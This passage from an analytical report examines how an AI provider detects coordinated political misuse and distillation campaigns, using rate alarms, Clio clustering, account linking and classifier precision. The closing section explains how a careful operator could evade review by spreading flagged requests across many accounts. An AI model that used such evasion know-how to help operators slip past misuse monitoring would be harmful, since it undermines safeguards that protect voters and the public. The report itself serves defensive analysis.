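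### Detecting a rise in rare violations

To avoid much of the effect of the news, a provider can count violations instead of political conversations. The difficulty is that violations are rare. Suppose it expects five in a weekly sample of 250,000 conversations, roughly the rate Anthropic reported before the midterms. Three standard deviations above five is 11.7, so the provider sets the alarm at 12 or more. The table shows how often that alarm goes off, compared with one for a sample ten times as large:

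| Change in the true violation rate | Sample of 250,000, alarm at 12 | Sample of 2.5 million, alarm at 70 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55% | 0.4% |
| Doubling | 30% | 99.9% |
| Tripling | 82% | Nearly 100% |

With the smaller sample, the provider would get a false alarm about once in 180 weeks, but it would miss a doubling more than two thirds of the time. The larger sample would detect even a 50% increase about 73% of the time.

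Small counts also distort the false-alarm rate. The three-standard-deviation rule should give a rate of about 0.13%, but the Poisson distribution has a longer upper tail than the normal distribution, so the true rate here is four times as high. Allévius and Höhle give a worse example, in which the seven previous counts are two ones and five twos. The rule would then raise an alarm at four, which would happen by chance about 9.5% of the time. A provider should therefore calculate the limit directly from a count distribution when it expects only a few cases.

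Total volume can't reveal a rise in violations, as the Election Day example in the last section showed. In a sample of 250,000 conversations, the tenfold rise in election use adds more than 11,000, while a doubling of violations adds five. Chance alone would make the new election total vary by more than 100 from one sample to the next.

The number of violations may also grow with public interest. Some violations come from ordinary users who don't know the rules. If these users break the rules at the same rate as before, a tenfold rise in election use could produce 50 violations with no organised misuse, and the alarm at 12 would almost certainly go off. To avoid this, the provider could compare violations with the number of election conversations, but five violations from an operation would still be hard to notice among 50.

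If a rise lasts for several weeks, CUSUM can make better use of the same small samples. Each week, the provider adds the number of violations to a running total and subtracts a fixed allowance. For Poisson counts, Bourazas gives the allowance as the difference between the two rates divided by the difference between their logarithms. For a doubling from five to ten violations a week, that is 5 / ln 2, or about 7.2, so the total tends to fall by 2.2 a week at the normal rate and rise by 2.8 a week at the doubled rate. But CUSUM needs several weeks to build up evidence, so it may miss an operation that is active only in the last few days of a campaign.

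### Thousands of tests at once

A provider doesn't know in advance which topic an operation will choose, so it may want to watch thousands. If it tests 2,000 topics every hour and each test has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it should expect an average of 2,000 × 24 × 0.001 = 48 false alarms a day. Related topics rise and fall together, so some days may have no false alarms and others several hundred.

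A stricter limit reduces false alarms but misses more real anomalies, as *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) warns. To get one false alarm a day, the provider would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.002% per test. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) shows how strict the limit must be in a large system. It checked 189 AI services hourly for more than four months, looking for undisclosed changes in the models' outputs, not for misuse. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% per hourly test would have produced more than 500 alarms by chance, but the study reported only 37 suspected changes.

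False-discovery control limits the expected share of alarms that are due to chance, rather than the number. The best-known version, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, uses each topic's p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a count at least that high. The provider ranks the 2,000 p-values from smallest to largest and sets a limit for each. If it accepts a false-discovery rate of 10%, the limit is 0.1 × 1/2,000 for the smallest, 0.1 × 2/2,000 for the second and so on. It then finds the last p-value below its limit and raises alarms for that topic and all those ranked before it.

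The limit for a topic therefore depends on how many others are unusual. If ten topics have p-values of 0.0004, all ten trigger alarms, because the tenth limit is 0.0005. If only one topic does, it triggers no alarm, because the first limit is 0.00005. This makes an operation that affects a single obscure topic harder to detect. If the operation raises that topic by an average of 3.5 standard deviations, a simple 0.1% test has about a 66% chance of detecting it in any one hour, compared with about 35% for a limit of 0.00005.

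On election night the opposite happens. If 200 topics have risen sharply because of the news, the limit for the next one is about 0.01, or 200 times looser than for a lone topic. The procedure counts those 200 as correct discoveries because their counts did rise. It controls only the alarms caused by chance, so legitimate interest can still set off many others.

Repeating the procedure every hour also creates a problem with false alarms. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, point out that if no topic ever changes, the first report from any test that eventually gives a false alarm will be entirely false, even if it takes 10,000 observations to arrive. They propose limiting the error in proportion to the expected monitoring time. For a 60-day campaign with hourly tests, a provider that accepted an overall error of 10% would divide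 0.1 by 1,440 hours and set the level at about 0.00007. If nothing unusual happened, its first alarm would then come after at least 14,400 hours on average, or about 20 months.

Other researchers limit errors over a recent period. *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (2021) gradually gives less weight to old decisions, so alarms from months ago matter little today. *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026) limits the chance of any false alarm within a moving window. Consecutive tests reuse much of the same data, so standard corrections don't apply directly, and the method sets its thresholds by simulation.

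A provider can also run fewer tests by working from broad groups to narrow ones. Allévius and Höhle describe a study of rabies in foxes in the German state of Hesse that monitored the whole state, its three administrative units and its 26 districts, and identified the districts where an outbreak occurred in March 2000. An AI provider could test a country, then groups of topics, then single topics. But a small operation may not show up in the broad tests, so the provider would still have to run some narrow tests all the time.

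### Evaluations on language-model traffic

AI providers have published very little about how well such alarms work on their own traffic, and no public evaluation appears to cover political misuse. The closest recent work is on model extraction, in which someone trains a copy of a model on its answers to many questions. Like an influence operation, an extraction campaign may use many accounts that each look ordinary.

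*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) tests whether the mix of queries in a period differs from the normal mix. Software first converts each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The test, called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), then adds the average similarity among the new queries to the average similarity among normal ones and subtracts twice the average similarity between the two groups. The result is close to zero if both groups have the same mix.

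With windows of 1,500 queries, the test gave false alarms in 0.3% of normal windows. It detected 59% of windows in which 5% of the queries came from an attacker, 94% when the share was 10%, and all of them when it was 25%. In a subset of the data, detection at the 5% share fell from 74% to 1% when the windows had only 100 queries. When attack queries made up 5% of the reference data, which was supposed to contain only normal traffic, 63% of clean windows set off an alarm.

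A test on real traffic over time gave much worse results. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, inserted simulated campaigns into WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. With thresholds meant to allow 1% false alarms, the false alarm rate was 11.6% for MMD and 14.2% for a test of how much traffic came from the busiest accounts. Thresholds set once on early weeks triggered alarms in 12% of later weeks without a campaign. One likely reason for the gap is that Liu and colleagues drew their normal windows and reference data at random from the same pool, so normal use never changed, while in Khilar's data it changed from week to week.

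Khilar then fixed the methods and ran them on 17 later weeks that were not used to design them. A scan of each week's whole population for unusual topic volumes detected 84% of the simple campaigns but gave false alarms 11.3% of the time. Two tests for groups of accounts with similar unusual topics detected 90% and 100%, with false alarm rates of 1% or less. These figures are uncertain, because Khilar calculates that even zero false alarms in 24 weeks would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 12%.

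The successful tests reacted to any coordinated change of topic, legitimate or not. When Khilar simulated a harmless team using several accounts to check a model against a standard set of maths problems, one of the tests raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks. The tests could detect a campaign only if it stood out more than the most distinctive group of ordinary users that week. During an election, that group might be a civics class whose students all ask about the same ballot measure the evening before an assignment is due.

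Baselines for narrow topics may be especially unreliable. ServeGen found clear daily cycles in total load, but *Prism* (2025), which analysed four sets of production traffic, found that an individual model's traffic at a given hour was almost no help in predicting its traffic at the same hour the next day. Traffic on a narrow topic may be equally erratic, in which case a separate baseline for each hour of the week would add little.

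The simulated campaigns were also very large relative to the traffic around them. Khilar's 50 accounts made up more than a tenth of every window, and at shares of 2.5% or less none of the tests combined a low false-alarm rate with good detection. Liu and colleagues tested no share below 5%. In the example from the last section, an operation that added 500 conversations to 50,000 on Election Day would have made up about 1% of the total.

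## Grouping similar conversations to find coordinated accounts

The influence operation in the Election Day example added only 500 conversations to more than 50,000, but those 500 would probably have resembled one another much more than ordinary questions do. If software sorted the 50,000 into groups of about 100, the operation might fill five of the 500 groups. An analyst could then notice a group titled "Write comments from parents opposing a school bond" among those about polling places and results. Totals also don't show whether the 500 conversations came from 500 parents or from ten accounts that share a payment card and stop work at the same time each day.

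A provider can therefore use software to group conversations with similar content into clusters, and can look for coordinated accounts, which appear separate but serve one purpose under common control. Clio, the Anthropic system mentioned above, is the best-documented tool for finding clusters in chatbot conversations.

### From conversations to clusters

Clio's designers wanted to help analysts find misuse that nobody had thought to look for. Tamkin and colleagues describe the steps it uses to turn raw conversations into a map of topics that analysts can browse. Suppose a user asks for ten online comments opposing a school bond in Ohio, each in the voice of a different parent.

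Clio first extracts attributes from each conversation, which the paper calls facets. Ordinary code counts the turns. Claude identifies the language and summarises the request in at most two sentences, leaving out names and other proper nouns. The summary here might be "write several comments from parents opposing a local school funding measure".

A second model converts the summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. Summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers even if their wording differs. Because Claude writes every summary in English, requests for the same comments in Spanish and in Vietnamese can have similar embeddings.

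Clio then groups the embeddings with a standard method called k-means. The analyst chooses a number of clusters, k, and the software places k centres among the embeddings. It assigns each conversation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its conversations, and repeats both steps until little changes. The aim is to make this total as small as possible:

total = Σ |xᵢ − μᵢ|²

In this formula, xᵢ is the embedding of conversation i and μᵢ is the centre of its cluster. Anthropic adjusts k to the sample size, sometimes using many thousands of clusters. It doesn't publish the values because they could reveal how much coordinated activity could occur without forming its own cluster. The method assigns every conversation to a cluster, so an unusual one joins the closest cluster even if it fits poorly.

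To name a cluster, Claude reads 50 random summaries from inside it and the 50 closest from outside it. It then writes a two-sentence description and a title of up to ten words that should fit the summaries inside the cluster but not those outside.

A large sample can produce thousands of clusters, so Clio also builds a hierarchy. Claude proposes broader categories, removes duplicates and assigns each cluster to the best match. In one of the paper's examples, 1,000 clusters form 100 groups, which form ten larger ones. Analysts can explore the result as a tree or a map, coloured by language, safety flags or growth rate. Growth rate is especially useful during an election, because a small cluster that doubles in a week stands out even when total political use is rising.

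### Accuracy and cost

To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages, covering 20 known categories such as financial planning. Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English, which is encouraging for a provider with few staff who speak the language of a country in crisis.

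Accuracy fell to 84% on 19,488 conversations about harmful subjects, which are closer to what a misuse team looks for. The researchers attributed the drop partly to Claude's tendency to avoid such material, which also lowered the quality of the test conversations. They also attributed it to overlapping categories. For example, a conversation about a fringe conspiracy theory may also promote a fake medical treatment.

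Checks on real conversations gave better results. Reviewers judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate, and the errors were mostly in long conversations where the summary left out some topics. Reviewers also checked 5,904 conversations in 183 clusters and found that, on average, 3% of those checked in each cluster didn't clearly belong. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI* (2025), a later study that used Clio, compared use across occupations and got similar results from analysing clusters and analysing individual conversations.

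These tests measured how well Clio sorts common subjects. The artificial categories contained almost 1,000 conversations each, while a political operation might produce a few dozen in the same sample. Tamkin and colleagues didn't report a more relevant test, which would be to plant conversations from a known operation in ordinary election traffic and check whether they formed a cluster that an analyst would notice.

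A run on 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81, of which $45 paid for Claude to read and summarise them. At the same prices, a million conversations would cost about $490, so a large provider could afford to run the system every day. Staff time is a tighter limit, because at 100 conversations per cluster, a million conversations would produce 10,000 cluster titles, and someone would have to decide which ones deserved attention.

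### Networks that Clio found

Anthropic runs Clio differently for safety work than for research. In research runs, it discards clusters below a minimum size. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of attacks on Clio's privacy protections, gives 50 chats as an example of that minimum. Safety runs keep small clusters, and a few authorised employees can trace the results to individual accounts. Those runs also cover some traffic from developers.

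Tamkin and colleagues report that in late September 2024 Anthropic found a network of automated accounts producing search engine spam. Many of the accounts had asked for keywords on the same topic to help web pages rank higher in search results. No single conversation broke the rules, since any shop owner might make the same request. The company concluded that someone was coordinating the accounts only after it investigated them, and then removed them.

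Another cluster contained sexually explicit role-play from many accounts that used the same complex prompt structure. Each conversation broke the rules this time, but Anthropic generally doesn't ban an account for one such violation. It banned these accounts because they were acting together.

Clio also drew attention to heavy traffic from several accounts that turned out to be reselling access to Claude. A reseller's account can carry requests from many unrelated people, so its mix of topics may look like that of many users.

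In several of these cases, a search for matching text would have missed the requests because of their format, but Clio grouped them because they had similar meanings. None of the networks was political. Tamkin and colleagues didn't report how many suspicious clusters proved harmless on investigation, so the cases show that the method can work but not how often. Designated staff read flagged conversations before taking action, and Anthropic didn't ban anyone based on a cluster alone.

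### The 2024 election run

In the months before the 2024 US election, Anthropic used Clio to look for political misuse that it hadn't anticipated. It first had a small, cheap model judge whether each conversation in a sample related to US politics, voting, democratic participation or the election, "even if only loosely". A narrower question could have excluded, for example, a fake local news story about crime that never mentioned a candidate.

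Clio then clustered the conversations that passed, and staff reviewed the clusters. Many were harmless, such as one about explaining the US political system. When a cluster looked suspicious, staff often ran Clio again and read a limited number of conversations, then removed accounts if the evidence justified it. A second run can divide a vague cluster into several specific ones. For example, it might split "Write political messages" into class exercises, student council speeches and fundraising e-mails with invented claims.

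Most of what Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, which its rules then prohibited, and the paper doesn't report finding a coordinated political network. The run is therefore good evidence that clustering can find people openly breaking a rule, but weak evidence that it can find a deceptive operation.

The yes-or-no question also applied to individual conversations, not to accounts. If the people behind an operation also used Claude to fix a website or write a job advertisement, those conversations would have been left out. Once a cluster looks suspicious, an investigator may therefore need to examine everything else its accounts have done.

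### Links between accounts

Researchers who study coordinated behaviour on social media have a similar problem, since a single post rarely reveals who is behind it. They often start with the traces that accounts leave, such as the links they share, the images they post and the times at which they are active. They then connect accounts that have more in common than chance would explain. An AI provider can do the same with its own records, although every kind of link has innocent explanations:

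| What the accounts share | What it may mean | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt template | One person wrote the instructions | A teacher or a popular website supplied it |
| Timing | One program or work shift controls the accounts | A debate has just ended |
| A network address | The users share an office or server | They share a university, phone network or VPN |
| A payment card | One person bought all the accounts | A family or employer pays |

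Anthropic used several of these links to investigate companies that had allegedly used Claude's answers to train their own models, a practice called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributes more than 150,000 exchanges to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The accounts had identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Anthropic also compared network addresses and request metadata, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

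However, grouping accounts by shared infrastructure can put unrelated customers together. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the distillation campaigns used commercial services that resell access to AI models, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. If an influence operation bought access from the same reseller, its accounts might share servers and payment details with those of unrelated customers. These links would identify the reseller, but the provider would still need to examine the content to find the operation's accounts.

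A provider can also give more weight to rare links than to common ones. One simple formula is:

weight = ln(total accounts / accounts with the trait)

Suppose 10,000 accounts are discussing an election. If 2,000 of them use the same phone company's network address, that link has a weight of ln(10,000/2,000), or about 1.6. If three of them share a payment card, that link has a weight of ln(10,000/3), or about 8.1, which is about five times as much.

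The provider must also decide how to turn pairs of linked accounts into groups. If it groups accounts A, B and C whenever A is linked to B and B to C, one shared university IP address can connect thousands of strangers. Requiring two or more kinds of link between accounts prevents much of this.

### A worked example

Suppose a provider examines five accounts on the day before a vote on rent control. It averages the embeddings of each account's requests and measures the similarity between two accounts, a and b:

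similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 if the two averages point in the same direction, and close to 0 if the accounts have little in common. To compare timing, the provider divides the day into 72 windows of 20 minutes:

overlap = windows when both accounts were active / windows when either was active

Account A was active in the windows starting at 9:00, 9:20, 9:40 and 10:00, and account B in those starting at 9:00, 9:20, 9:40 and 10:20. They shared three of the five windows in which either was active, an overlap of 0.6. The provider links two accounts if their similarity is at least 0.9 and their overlap is at least 0.5.

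| Pair | Similarity | Overlap | Linked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.96 | 0.60 | Yes |
| A and C | 0.93 | 0.60 | Yes |
| B and C | 0.95 | 0.60 | Yes |
| A and D | 0.94 | 0.14 | No |
| A and E | 0.22 | 0.60 | No |

Accounts A, B and C form a group. D made similar requests at other times of day, while E worked the same hours as A on something unrelated.

Timing alone would be a poor way to identify coordinated accounts. If two unrelated accounts each picked four of the 72 windows at random, they would have at least three in common about once in 3,800 pairs. But 10,000 accounts make about 50 million pairs, so around 13,000 of them would match by chance. Unrelated accounts match more often during a political event, because people write at similar times. If everyone writes in the four hours after a televised debate, there are only 12 windows to choose from, and about one pair in 15 matches.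 The similarity rule would remove many of these pairs, but a smaller share than usual, because the debate also gives people the same subject to write about.

Now suppose A, B and C are members of a tenants' union. At 8:55 an organiser e-mailed them a prompt for writing to the city council, with a space for their own experiences, and they pasted it into the chatbot. Their scores could be the same as those of three fake tenants run by one employee of a public relations firm. The harmless maths team in Khilar's simulations set off alarms for much the same reason.

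Other records may help distinguish the two cases. The union members probably signed up months apart, pay with their own cards and also ask about recipes or homework. The employee may have created all three accounts on the same afternoon and used them for nothing else. But a union might buy subscriptions for its members and have them work at its office, so they would share a card and a network address too. A provider's records may not show whether three real people are speaking for themselves, which is what matters most.

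### Tools since 2024

In August 2026 Anthropic renamed Clio, the tool behind its midterm figures, to Anthropic Insights. The tool clusters Claude's answers to open-ended questions and counts its answers to multiple-choice ones. Multiple-choice questions can measure known kinds of misuse, but finding new kinds still requires open-ended questions.

Results depend heavily on the wording of the questions. Anthropic revised its own questions many times over several weeks, according to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), its report on a trial with outside researchers. The outside researchers tested their questions on the public WildChat conversations, but some that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. A provider wouldn't have weeks to revise questions during a coup or a riot, but it could prepare some about common kinds of political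 misuse in advance.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if a question asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however minor. For example, if a provider asked "How does this user try to influence voters?", even a conversation about finding a polling place might end up in a cluster about persuasion. Anthropic recommends allowing an answer such as "nothing notable". It also warns that cluster descriptions sometimes overstate harm, partly because the instructions to Claude favour clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour.

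*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes a different Anthropic tool, which examines one account in depth instead of comparing many. Claude first condenses each request and answer, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (pieces of text), into a few hundred tokens. It then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually from a single user, and writes a report on what the user is doing. The report rates the potential harm and cites specific interactions, which a reviewer can check along with a random selection of others.

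Anthropic developed this method for a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. A request to click a button on a website could come from someone testing the site or from someone faking clicks on advertisements, and the difference may become clear only after hundreds of requests. In political work, too, inventing a biography, translating an article and shortening a comment are all ordinary tasks, but one account doing all three for 40 different "voters" would look suspicious.

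Reviewers judged 96% of the individual summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to assess harm. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its instructions hadn't specifically mentioned. Apart from the work of known testers, the most harmful behaviour it had found was a small amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. Sumers and colleagues reported no results for elections, but Anthropic has since used both this method and Clio to investigate misuse.

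Clio can find 50 accounts that each make one similar request, which a report on any single account would miss. Clio would scatter one account's varied tasks across different clusters, but hierarchical summarisation can connect them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns* reports that Anthropic has also built tools specifically to detect coordinated accounts and strengthened identity checks for some types of account.

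Work elsewhere has focused more on ordinary use. Tamkin and colleagues cite a study that sorted 80,000 conversations on Microsoft's Bing Copilot into 25 categories, and another that identified 66 common uses from 10,000 ChatGPT conversations. *Urania* (2025) followed Clio's approach but added differential privacy, which uses noise to mathematically guarantee that the results reveal little about any one person. It produced about 4,000 summaries and used Google's Gemini to organise them into about 70 themes. Such a system suits published research better than investigations, because the noise that protects individuals can also hide a small group of accounts.

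### Rare events, intent and other providers

Clustering works best on misuse that recurs across many similar conversations. If a provider has seven million conversations in a week and runs Clio on a random 250,000 of them, an operation that produced 500 conversations would contribute about 18 to the sample, perhaps too few to form a cluster. A single request to identify a protester in a photograph has almost no chance of forming one, and would probably be grouped with ordinary questions about pictures. A classifier that checks each conversation is better suited to such cases. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that Clio can't prove that a type of misuse is absent, so a run that finds nothing is only weak evidence that none occurred.

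Removing proper nouns can also blur political differences. Fake comments attacking one candidate and fake comments attacking her opponent may have nearly the same summary and fall into one cluster, even if different groups produced them. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that their privacy measures may hide some clusters about public figures or organisations. In the 2024 version, analysts couldn't break results down by location, which would have made it harder to examine a crisis in one country.

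Even a precise cluster may not reveal what people intend to do. Twenty accounts that translate articles about a French election into English could belong to a newsletter for expatriates or a network of fake news sites. The conversations might be identical, because the network would deceive readers through how it published the articles and under what name. An investigator would have to look for the text online to tell the two apart.

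Each provider also sees only how people use its own models. If an operation wrote articles with one company's model and translated them with another's, the first company might see a busy writer and the second a busy translator, and neither could connect the two by clustering its own conversations. Companies can fill some of these gaps by sharing information, as Anthropic and its partners did in the distillation cases. Anthropic has also worked with Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud to detect election misuse by people who reach Claude through those companies.

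## False alarms and missed operations

A provider that counts, clusters and classifies conversations during an election may get more alerts than its staff can investigate. The share of those alerts that are correct depends on the classifier's accuracy and on how common misuse is relative to ordinary use.

### Precision during a surge

Suppose a provider runs a classifier on 100,000 election conversations, 392 of which break the provider's rules. The classifier flags 95% of the violations, or about 372, and wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,608 conversations, or about 996. Its precision, the share of flagged conversations that are violations, is therefore 372 in 1,368, or about 27%. If ordinary election use then grows tenfold and misuse stays the same, the classifier still flags 372 violations but now flags about 9,961 legitimate conversations, and its precision drops to about 3.6%.

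Bayes' rule gives the same result for any set of numbers:

precision = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

Here b is the base rate, s is the share of violations that the classifier flags and f is the share of legitimate conversations that it flags. Before any flag, the odds that a conversation breaks the rules are 1 to 254. A flag multiplies these odds by s/f, which is 95 here, and raises them to about 1 to 2.7. During the surge, the odds start at 1 to 2,541, so a flag raises them only to about 1 to 27.

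The 392 comes from Anthropic's October figures, 0.002% for violations and 0.51% for election conversations, on the assumption that every violation was in an election conversation. The tenfold growth matches the rise in the election share that Anthropic reported for Election Day. The 95%, the 1% and the constant level of misuse are also assumptions.

The result is sensitive to all of these assumptions. If the true violation rate were half what the small sample suggests, precision before the surge would be 16%, and if it were double, precision would be 43%. If misuse grew tenfold along with ordinary use, precision would stay at 27%, but staff would have ten times as many alerts. A big news event may also raise the false-alarm rate, for example because more people paste in propaganda and ask whether it is true. If that rate rose to 2% during the surge, precision would be 1.8%.

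Smaller elections reduce precision much less. The May primaries raised the political share of Claude conversations by about 20%, according to *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*. A rise of that size in ordinary use would lower precision from 27% to 24%.

Low precision also leads to missed violations because reviewers have limited time. If each alert takes five minutes to review, the 1,368 alerts before the surge would occupy about 14 people for an eight-hour shift, and the 10,333 alerts during it would occupy about 108. If the provider still had 14 reviewers and they picked alerts at random, they would find about 49 violations instead of 372.

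A second automated check can reduce the queue. If it keeps 90% of the correct alerts and 5% of the false ones, about 335 violations and 498 false alarms would remain, and precision would rise from 3.6% to 40%. But this assumes the second check doesn't repeat the mistakes of the first. Two versions of the same model might both mistake a satirical speech for a real attempt at impersonation.

### What is known about classifier errors

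The most detailed public evidence about errors in a chatbot provider's classifiers comes from a 2024 study in which Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to check Anthropic's. They took a random sample of Claude.ai conversations and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how likely each one was to involve concerning behaviour, from 1 (least likely) to 5. For each cluster of conversations, they compared the average rating with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, so the two measures broadly agreed.

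The clusters where they disagreed were more informative. The classifiers often flagged harmless requests for help with job applications, possibly because CVs, like requests to track or target someone, contain a lot of personal information. They also wrongly flagged security-related programming questions and conversations about choosing profile pictures or the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures.

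In other clusters, the classifiers flagged too few conversations. They often missed translations of sexually explicit material, which Anthropic's rules forbid. They flagged 60% of the conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in one about unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes. Claude may still have refused requests that the classifiers missed.

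None of the errors in these examples involved politics, but similar errors could occur there. A classifier might wrongly flag a list of campaign volunteers, which contains as much personal information as a pile of CVs, or miss an operation that translates propaganda, even if it recognises the original text. The correlation can't show how common such errors are, because it compares averages for whole clusters and doesn't give the share of violations missed or of legitimate conversations flagged.

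The check also treated Claude's concern scores as correct. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes the company's current classifiers as Claude models with special instructions or extra training. If the classifiers used in 2024 were also Claude models, some of their agreement with the scores may reflect shared mistakes, and a harmful conversation that both missed would not have counted as an error.

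More recent error rates for political content are hard to find. The election tests that Anthropic published in April 2026 measure how models respond, not how accurately classifiers flag misuse. A model can respond appropriately in a conversation that a classifier then wrongly flags. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8% of them. In longer simulated conversations that copied the tactics of influence operations, they responded appropriately 94% and 90% of the time, respectively.

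Small tests also can't rule out error rates that matter at scale. Even with a perfect score on the 300 legitimate prompts, the true error rate could be as high as about 1%, the rate that produced nearly 1,000 false alarms in the example above.

Counting the answers that a provider's software blocks wouldn't measure misuse either. Rijo points out that under Anthropic's November policy, a block doesn't by itself indicate a violation.

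### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends is the best-known failure of inference from query volume. It used the frequency of certain searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published the same measure from laboratory and clinical reports, but usually about two weeks later, so a reliable estimate from searches would have given early warning.

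During the 2012–13 flu season, Google's estimate rose to more than double the CDC's figure. Alarming news coverage, which many people blamed, can make healthy people search for flu symptoms, but it could explain only part of the error. Google's estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, including long periods without a panic, and the system had handled earlier scares over bird flu and swine flu.

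Changes to Google's own search engine were a more likely cause. In June 2011 the company began suggesting additional search terms, and in February 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever or cough. Both changes probably led to more flu-related searches without any increase in flu. A product change can mislead an AI provider in the same way. If its app adds a button labeled "Where do I vote?", thousands of accounts will send identical questions, which could trigger both a volume alarm and a check for shared prompt templates.

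Google's method of choosing search terms also caused problems. It searched 50 million terms for those that best matched 1,152 data points, and some, such as searches about high school basketball, matched only because they, like flu, peaked in winter. Staff removed these by hand, but the original system still missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which began outside the usual season. A provider that searched thousands of topics for those that rose before a few known influence operations would probably find many that had risen by coincidence.

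Google Flu Trends was still useful when combined with other data. A projection from the CDC's older reports had an average error 36% smaller than Google's, and combining the two sources cut Google's error by more than half. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) published *Twitter* as a reply to a letter from Broniatowski, Paul and Dredze. They agreed that such data had potential, and wrote that the problems of Google Flu Trends did not affect every big data project and were not inherent to the field.

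Google could compare its flu estimates with the CDC's figures every week, and the errors still lasted for two years. No independent agency counts political misuse of chatbots, so an AI provider whose alerts were wrong just as often might not find out.

### Who is likely to be flagged by mistake

False alarms don't fall evenly on all users. Many people whose work involves politics have to handle the same material as a propagandist or make similar requests:

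| User | Legitimate activity | What it may look like |
|---|---|---|
| Journalist | Rebuilding a fake ballot notice to explain how it deceives people | Election misinformation |
| Researcher | Generating 500 propaganda posts to test a detector | Mass-produced propaganda |
| Campaign worker | Rewriting one letter for 40 districts | Fake grassroots support |
| Election official | Drafting notices about a moved polling place | Impersonating an official |
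| Exile | Writing about politics at home under a pseudonym, through a VPN | A foreign operation posing as local people |
| Protester | Asking which police unit appears in a video | Tracking or identifying people |

Reporters use the service for politics more than most people do, so they are more likely to be flagged by mistake. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of legitimate conversations at random, a voter with two election chats has a 2% chance of at least one flag, while a reporter with 50 has a chance of about 40%. A provider could wait for three flags before reviewing an account, which would reduce the reporter's risk to 1.4%. That risk would probably be higher in practice, because a classifier that wrongly flags one conversation about fake ballots is likely to flag the next one too.

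A change in the rules can turn correct flags into false alarms. If Anthropic still used a classifier built for its 2024 ban on campaigning, the classifier would flag campaign staff for work the company now permits.

Public data on appeals gives only a rough idea of how often companies penalise people by mistake. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) covers the half-year of the 2024 US election, and Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) covers the same months a year later:

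| | July–December 2024 | July–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.1 million | 1.45 million |
| Appeals | 36,000 | 52,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,500 | 1,700 |
| Overturned, as a share of appeals | 4.2% | 3.3% |
| Overturned, as a share of bans | 0.14% | 0.12% |

The last two rows suggest very different numbers of wrongly banned users in late 2025. There were 1,700 if all of them appealed and won, but about 47,000 if the users who appealed were typical of everyone banned. The true number could also fall outside that range, since reviewers may reject valid appeals, and people who did nothing wrong are probably more likely to appeal than spammers.

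These totals are of little use for studying elections because they cover bans for every reason, including, in the later period, use from unsupported countries. The 2025 figures also have no breakdown by rule or type of user. Even if Anthropic had later reversed all of its roughly 100 election-related enforcement actions from 2024, those reversals would have made up less than a tenth of the successful appeals in half a year.

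An appeal also can't restore lost time, so a campaign worker who loses an account on the Friday before a Tuesday vote may not get it back until after the result. The investigation may harm exiles and protesters more than the ban, because staff may read conversations that contain real names and plans.

### How operations escape notice

A provider can learn of false alarms from users who complain that they lost their accounts by mistake. Missed influence operations prompt no such complaints, so the provider has to search for them to estimate how many it misses.

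One way to find violations the classifier missed is to read a random sample of the conversations it didn't flag. In the example above, it missed about 20 of the 392 violations, or roughly one in every 5,000 unflagged conversations. Reviewers would need to read about 50,000 to find ten. During the tenfold surge, they would need to read about 500,000.

Comparing two independent sources takes less work and gives an estimate of how many accounts a provider has missed. Suppose a provider's classifiers find 30 accounts that belong to influence operations and tips from other companies identify 20, with 12 accounts on both lists. The classifiers found 12 of the 20 accounts in the tips, or 60%. If they also found 60% of all such accounts, the total is about 50. The two lists contain 38 different accounts, so about 12 remain undiscovered. This estimate will be too low if both sources tend to find large,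 careless operations and miss small, careful ones.

The rules that protect legitimate users can also help small operators avoid detection. Suppose an operator words requests carefully, so the classifier flags only 10% of them, and three flags on an account prompt a review. If one account makes 50 requests, it has an 89% chance of being reviewed. If the operator spreads those requests evenly over ten accounts, the chance that any account is reviewed falls to about 8%. The provider could add up flags across linked accounts, but then a newsroom's staff, who share an office network, might together reach three flags.

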